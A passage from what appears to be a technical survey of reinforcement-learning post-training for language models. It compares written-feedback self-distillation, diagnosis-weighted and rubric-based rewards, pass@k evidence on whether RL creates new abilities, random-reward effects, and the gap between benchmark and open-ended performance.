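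On LiveCodeBench, VPD reached 49.6%, SDPO 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%. Li and colleagues followed the original set-up, so these scores also come from problems the models had practised on. Their GRPO run did better than the original one, which reduced SDPO's lead over GRPO from 7.6 points to 1.7. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, VPD averaged 77.2%, SDPO 74.4% and GRPO 73.1%. VPD took 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

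Li and colleagues also report two cases where these methods break down:

- **Models without instruction training.** When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model straight after pretraining, SDPO's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Such a model may not understand feedback well enough to use it. VPD delayed the collapse but still finished behind GRPO.
- **Hard mathematics.** SDPO collapsed here too, and VPD again only delayed it. GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH-500. The suggested reason is that imprecise feedback steers the policy towards wrong steps and discourages it from exploring.

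DeepSeek-R1 combined both conditions and succeeded with a right-or-wrong reward, which written feedback has not yet improved on in that setting.

### Feedback that fits the attempt

A reference solution may follow a different route from the policy's attempt, which makes it hard to tell where the attempt went wrong. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) gave the self-teacher a critique of each step in the attempt instead of a reference solution. The resulting policy scored 5.27 percentage points higher than one trained with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The critique changed probabilities mainly at the steps where the reasoning failed.

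Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, checked the self-teacher's guidance at individual tokens. For each next token that the policy or the teacher gave a probability above 2%, they had small Qwen3 models continue from it many times and counted how often the answer was correct. Many differences between policy and teacher were only stylistic, such as "four" instead of "4". The guidance pointed towards success more reliably in failed attempts than in successful ones, although the match was weak in both. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions, the match averaged 0.044 in failed attempts and 0.011 in successful ones, on the same scale from −1 to +1. This suggests applying written feedback mainly to failures and leaving successful attempts to the ordinary reward.

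### Using a diagnosis to direct the score

Text can also show which parts of an output an update should apply to, while a score decides the update's direction. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model to write interactive web applications. A judge reads each program and checks it against a rubric of required behaviours. Invalid programs get a reward of 0, programs that would crash get 0.1, and the rest get between 0.2 and 1, depending on how serious their failures are. For each failure, the judge also identifies the code that probably caused it.

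GRPO computes one advantage per application as usual, and the diagnosis then sets a weight for each token:

| Part of the program | Weight if the advantage is negative | Weight if it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the judge blames for a failure | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Code connected to it | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose an application has an advantage of −0.8 because a button does nothing. The code that handles the click gets −2.4, a variable that code changes gets −1.2, and the page layout gets −0.8. If the same application had been the best of a poor group, with an advantage of +0.8, the layout would get +0.96 and the faulty code only +0.8.

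Jin and colleagues trained a model with 124 billion parameters and tested it on MiniAppBench, a set of requests for small web applications:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 only if the application meets every criterion | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, always penalising the blamed code | 37.00% |
| Graded reward with diagnostic weights | 41.25% |

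Adding the diagnosis to the graded reward raised the benchmark result by 8.25 points. The gain was smaller when the diagnosis overrode the score and penalised faulty code even in the better applications. The weights make many updates larger, so part of the gain could come from the size of the updates. Applying the same weights to randomly chosen code would separate that effect from the effect of the diagnosis. The final model also scored 4.48 points higher on a second benchmark of interactive applications, and slightly higher on tests of code editing, instruction following and reasoning. It showed no sign of the losses that SDPO caused outside its training subject.

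### Tasks without ground truth

Most tests in this section use code, puzzles, mathematics or multiple-choice science, where a program can check the answer. Hübotter and colleagues leave the question unresolved for open-ended writing, and Adhinarta and colleagues limit their criticism to checkable tasks. Web applications are only partly checkable, because a button either works or doesn't, but many designs are acceptable.

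Two experiments compare text with scores on medical and scientific questions. Both put the rubric in the self-teacher's prompt instead of converting it into a weighted score. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in quality across four Qwen models. On medical questions, the average gain was 6.1 points with the rubric as text and 5.9 with GRPO. On science questions, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. The text method needed no judge during training, while GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone. With a stronger judge, GRPO sometimes outperformed the text method.

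Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, report a clear win for text on three models. Both experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench:

| Experiment | Before training | GRPO | Rubric as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| Bablani and colleagues | 16.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 to 21.5 |

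Different judges graded the two experiments, so only the gains are comparable. GRPO gained 9.4 points in one experiment and 2.4 in Bablani and colleagues', where it had far fewer training prompts and half as many attempts per prompt. The advantage they found may therefore come from a weak GRPO run. According to both papers, a rubric makes better feedback than a reference answer. An open-ended question has many good answers, and a reference pulls the policy towards one of them.

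Rubrics are a limited test of written feedback, because the self-teacher is given the same criteria whatever the policy wrote. Training without a judge avoids the judge's mistakes, but the feedback still lacks whatever the rubric omits (see the section on written criteria). Both experiments also grade the finished policies with rubrics, so they can't show whether a reader without the rubric would prefer the new answers.

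*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO using a user's next message, such as a complaint or a correction, as feedback, so it needs neither a rubric nor a judge. Under idealised assumptions, this amounts to optimising for what the user wants.

Song and colleagues' creative-writing experiments also train on critiques of individual open-ended answers, but language models judged the results, so they don't show whether critiques produce essays or medical advice that people prefer. They also leave open whether the gains last through long training. Bad critiques are another risk. If a critic wrongly objects to a sound medical warning, SDPO would lower the probability of that warning's tokens in particular, whereas a score that is slightly too low would spread its effect over the whole answer.

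## Can a better reward bring out abilities that ordinary training leaves unused?

Written feedback helped a model trained with SDPO solve some coding problems that it almost never solved before training. Whether a better reward can do the same depends on what the pretrained model lacks. If the model already solves a problem occasionally, a simple reward is often enough to make it reliable, and on some tasks even random rewards have helped. If it almost never solves the problem, a reward for partial progress may help it start learning, but the most direct evidence for this comes from a single maths problem.

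### Two kinds of unused ability

"Using the full capabilities" of a pretrained model can mean getting it to do reliably what it already does sometimes, or getting it to do something it almost never does. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes these cases by measuring how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and how well it carries out each step of a solution in isolation.

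| Complete solutions | Individual steps | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes correct | Reliable | Make correct solutions more frequent |
| Almost never correct | Reliable | Combine the steps |
| Almost never correct | Unreliable | Teach the missing skills |

In the first case, Qu expects an ordinary right-or-wrong reward to work. In the second, it works only if the policy happens to produce complete solutions often enough to learn from them. In the third, the model probably needs more pretraining or worked examples before reinforcement learning can help.

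### Success in many attempts

The usual measure of what lies within a model's reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if the model finds a solution only rarely.

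Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, with these invented success rates:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The easy problem accounts for the whole gain at $k=1$. At $k=256$ it makes no difference, because both models are certain to solve it. The decline on the hard problem lowers the score at $k=1$ by only about one point, but it cuts the chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts from 99% to 23%.

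Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw this pattern in practice. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems and sampled 256 answers to each test problem:

| Test and model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, before training | 64.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
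| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, before training | 7.4% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the final drop amounts to two problems. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. High pass@k scores on such tests can therefore overstate a model's mathematical ability.

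### Trained models that fall behind

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison central to the debate in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the starting models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

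To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's did not restore its lost coverage.

They also measured the gap between a trained policy's pass@1 and its starting model's pass@256, a rough estimate of how much ability training leaves unused. On held-out competition problems, the gap was 42.6 to 43.9 points for all six algorithms they tried, so changing the algorithm made little difference. All six used right-or-wrong rewards, so the experiment can't show whether a better reward would have narrowed the gap.

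Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training produces no fundamentally new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the starting model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from solutions written by a stronger model, beat its starting model at every $k$. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same.

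### Longer training and hidden gains

ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve problems the starting model could not. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that these gains came on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the starting model had little to forget. They reproduced the trade-off between learning and forgetting with a small image classifier that had been trained on some classes far more often than others. Reinforcement learning on the rare classes raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. On mathematics, which language models already know well, such forgetting could hide gains on hard problems.

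Chen and colleagues give another reason why pass@256 can fall while a model learns something new. In a typical run, the policy makes eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the policy's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, which makes its pass@256 nearly 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the policy on fewer solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

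During the same training, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on hard benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups. The experiment instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, which made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers. The researchers' full method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Its pass@1 was 9.9%,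 slightly below GRPO's 10.8%. Answers were still checked only as right or wrong, so changing how training used the reward recovered the lost coverage.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss of ability is unavoidable. In Liu's model, the policy chooses from a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and training only changes how often the policy chooses each one. If each strategy can solve a problem that no other strategy can, any change that raises average accuracy lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Pass@k falls at large $k$ if the success rate falls on the hardest problems.

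The theorem can fail when one strategy is nearly as good as each specialist, because the policy can switch to it and improve on average without getting worse at anything. More importantly, the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, so the policy cannot invent a strategy or get better at one. That assumption already contains Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier".

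### When training produces something new

The ideal test would use a model whose pretraining is completely known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built such a test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models and synthetic arithmetic stories. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

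On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on problems of that length and on longer ones that it had almost never solved. These results are consistent with the findings on both sides of the dispute, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problem, while experiments that report new abilities tend to use tasks that pretraining barely covered.

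Some prior exposure still seems necessary. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when that kind of story made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. At 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems, although the pretraining examples had only two operations each.

Having all the individual skills isn't always enough either. Qu trained three small language models on tasks that combine simple operations. Some could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and they did not improve. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the operations made reinforcement learning effective. The outlook is worse when the task also needs an unfamiliar operation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning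 Post-Training* (2026) found that practising basic data-structure skills helped little with a harder structure that required a new way of dividing points.

By late 2026 the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities had narrowed. Qu argues that the question can't be answered until one specifies what the starting model can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly makes common solutions reliable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view, reporting that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

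*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect new abilities to be hard to learn. It proves that, in the worst case, training with rewards for final outcomes needs exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model. The proof doesn't show how hard typical tasks are.

### A richer reward on one hard problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a more informative reward brings out more ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. One reward checked only the final answer. The other used a judge to give partial credit for five key steps, with later steps worth much more.

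| Training | Ordinary model | Model first trained on the correct answer | Model first trained to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

Partial credit helped the ordinary model enormously but made almost no difference for the model that already answered correctly about a quarter of the time. We would expect this if a richer reward helps mainly when complete solutions are rare.

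The experiment has serious limits as evidence about open-ended tasks. Clay and colleagues built the partial-credit reward from a known solution, so it contained an outline of what to do. A judge for a research plan or an essay would have no such outline and might reward the wrong steps. They also trained and tested the policy on the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy learned anything it could use on other problems.

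The rarity of successes may not fully explain why the right-or-wrong reward did so badly. At a 3.9% success rate, about a quarter of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. In another experiment, which trained Qwen2-7B to produce a particular film quotation, a right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%. The maths run might therefore have succeeded with more training. The benefit of a graded reward is clearer for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which at first produced the quotation 0.5% of the time. It reached 10% with the right-or-wrong reward and nearly 50% with a score for how closely its text matched the quotation.

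The last column of the table shows that training with partial credit can also stall. The model trained to avoid the answer learned to complete some of the steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer.

Developers can also change the training problems instead of the reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes how training on easier problems can help when a model fails every attempt at harder ones, because the skills it learns can transfer.

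### When crude or random rewards are enough

Some abilities emerge with almost no help from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training with random rewards, or even rewards for wrong answers, improved the maths scores of Qwen models. Other model families did not benefit in the same way.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks. The table shows four of their settings. Operation is part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and SynLogic consists of synthetic logic puzzles. Majority voting rewards answers that match the policy's most common answer.

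| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 56.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 26.4% |

Random and wrong rewards helped mainly where the model's pass@k was already high. Rewarding correct answers gave the best or joint-best result on every test.

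One rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time. But it could not complete any of the Operation questions this way, and random rewards still nearly doubled its score on them. Prior exposure may contribute to the gains in mathematics, but it can't fully explain them.

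It is still puzzling that random rewards help at all, because a reward that is independent of the answer reinforces good and bad answers equally on average. One proposal is that GRPO's clipping rule favours answers the model was already likely to give, which helps if those answers tend to be right. Another is that strong models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that the state of the model itself affects how much it gains from training. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One version was saved shortly before the start of mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected data, and the other shortly after. The later version gained more on synthetic arithmetic: 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set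 of answers, and 13.7 versus 2.9 with another.

They propose using random rewards to probe what a model could do with further training. Because the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, any improvement must draw on something the model already has. OLMo-2 went through three stages:

- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped.
- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3.
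- Early in mid-training, random rewards alone added an average of 26.8 points to a start of 13.5%.

In the second stage, the model seemed almost incapable of the task, but training with a simple correctness check as the reward brought out most of the ability. Its ordinary accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what training could achieve.

The probe is noisy, however. Four of the eight random-reward runs in the third stage accounted for most of the gain. Across 12 saved versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. A large gain is evidence of an unused ability, but a model that doesn't improve may still have the ability.

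Random rewards can also do damage. When Clay and colleagues used them to train OLMo 3 on 100 maths prompts, the model's accuracy on school-level problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed. When they trained it with random rewards on a broad mixture of prompts, all of these abilities collapsed.

### What weak rewards imply about expressiveness

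If a weak reward brings out an ability, the reward's expressiveness was not holding that ability back. Rewarding Qwen for matching its own majority vote raised its MATH-500 score by 28.6 points, compared with 30.2 points when the reward used correct answers. The model needed to become more consistent, and majority voting was enough to guide it without any outside information about which answers were right. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which starting a response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning without training the model.

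On the SynLogic puzzles, by contrast, correct rewards added 41 points, and no other reward in the table added more than nine. A large gain required an accurate reward, but one bit per attempt was enough. Neither experiment rules out further gains from a richer reward, since the trained models still failed 29% of the MATH-500 problems and 57% of the puzzles.

### Can the performance of frontier models settle the question?

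The most capable models are still weaker on open-ended work than their benchmark scores suggest. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models, tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two have almost the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

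This is the pattern one would expect if reward models were the bottleneck, since training on open-ended work depends on them. At least four other explanations predict the same pattern:

| Explanation | How it would produce weaker open-ended work |
|---|---|
| Reward | Judges miss important qualities or reward superficial ones |
| Data | Models see finished reports but few records of the decisions and dead ends behind them |
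| Exploration | Models almost never produce an excellent attempt for the reward to reinforce |
| Context | Models don't know what colleagues have tried or what the organisation needs |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks overstate ability on checkable tasks, or people grade open-ended work more strictly |

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons to take the last two seriously. Its tasks require models to gather context and use tools, but benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Many benchmarks also measure progress against earlier models instead of against people, so part of the gap could come from comparing two standards.

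The observation can't separate these explanations because a research plan differs from a maths problem in all five factors at once: how developers can reward it, how many examples exist, how often a model succeeds by chance, how much background it requires and how people grade it. Comparing two models on the same tasks doesn't solve the problem, because their developers also used different data and training methods. The 17-point difference between Fable and Astra shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly at this work, but not why.

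The weaknesses Hong found are also ambiguous. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, which could reflect poor exploration or training that never rewarded anything better. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That would be a serious flaw in a reward model, but a capable judge could make the same mistake without Epoch's criteria for good work.
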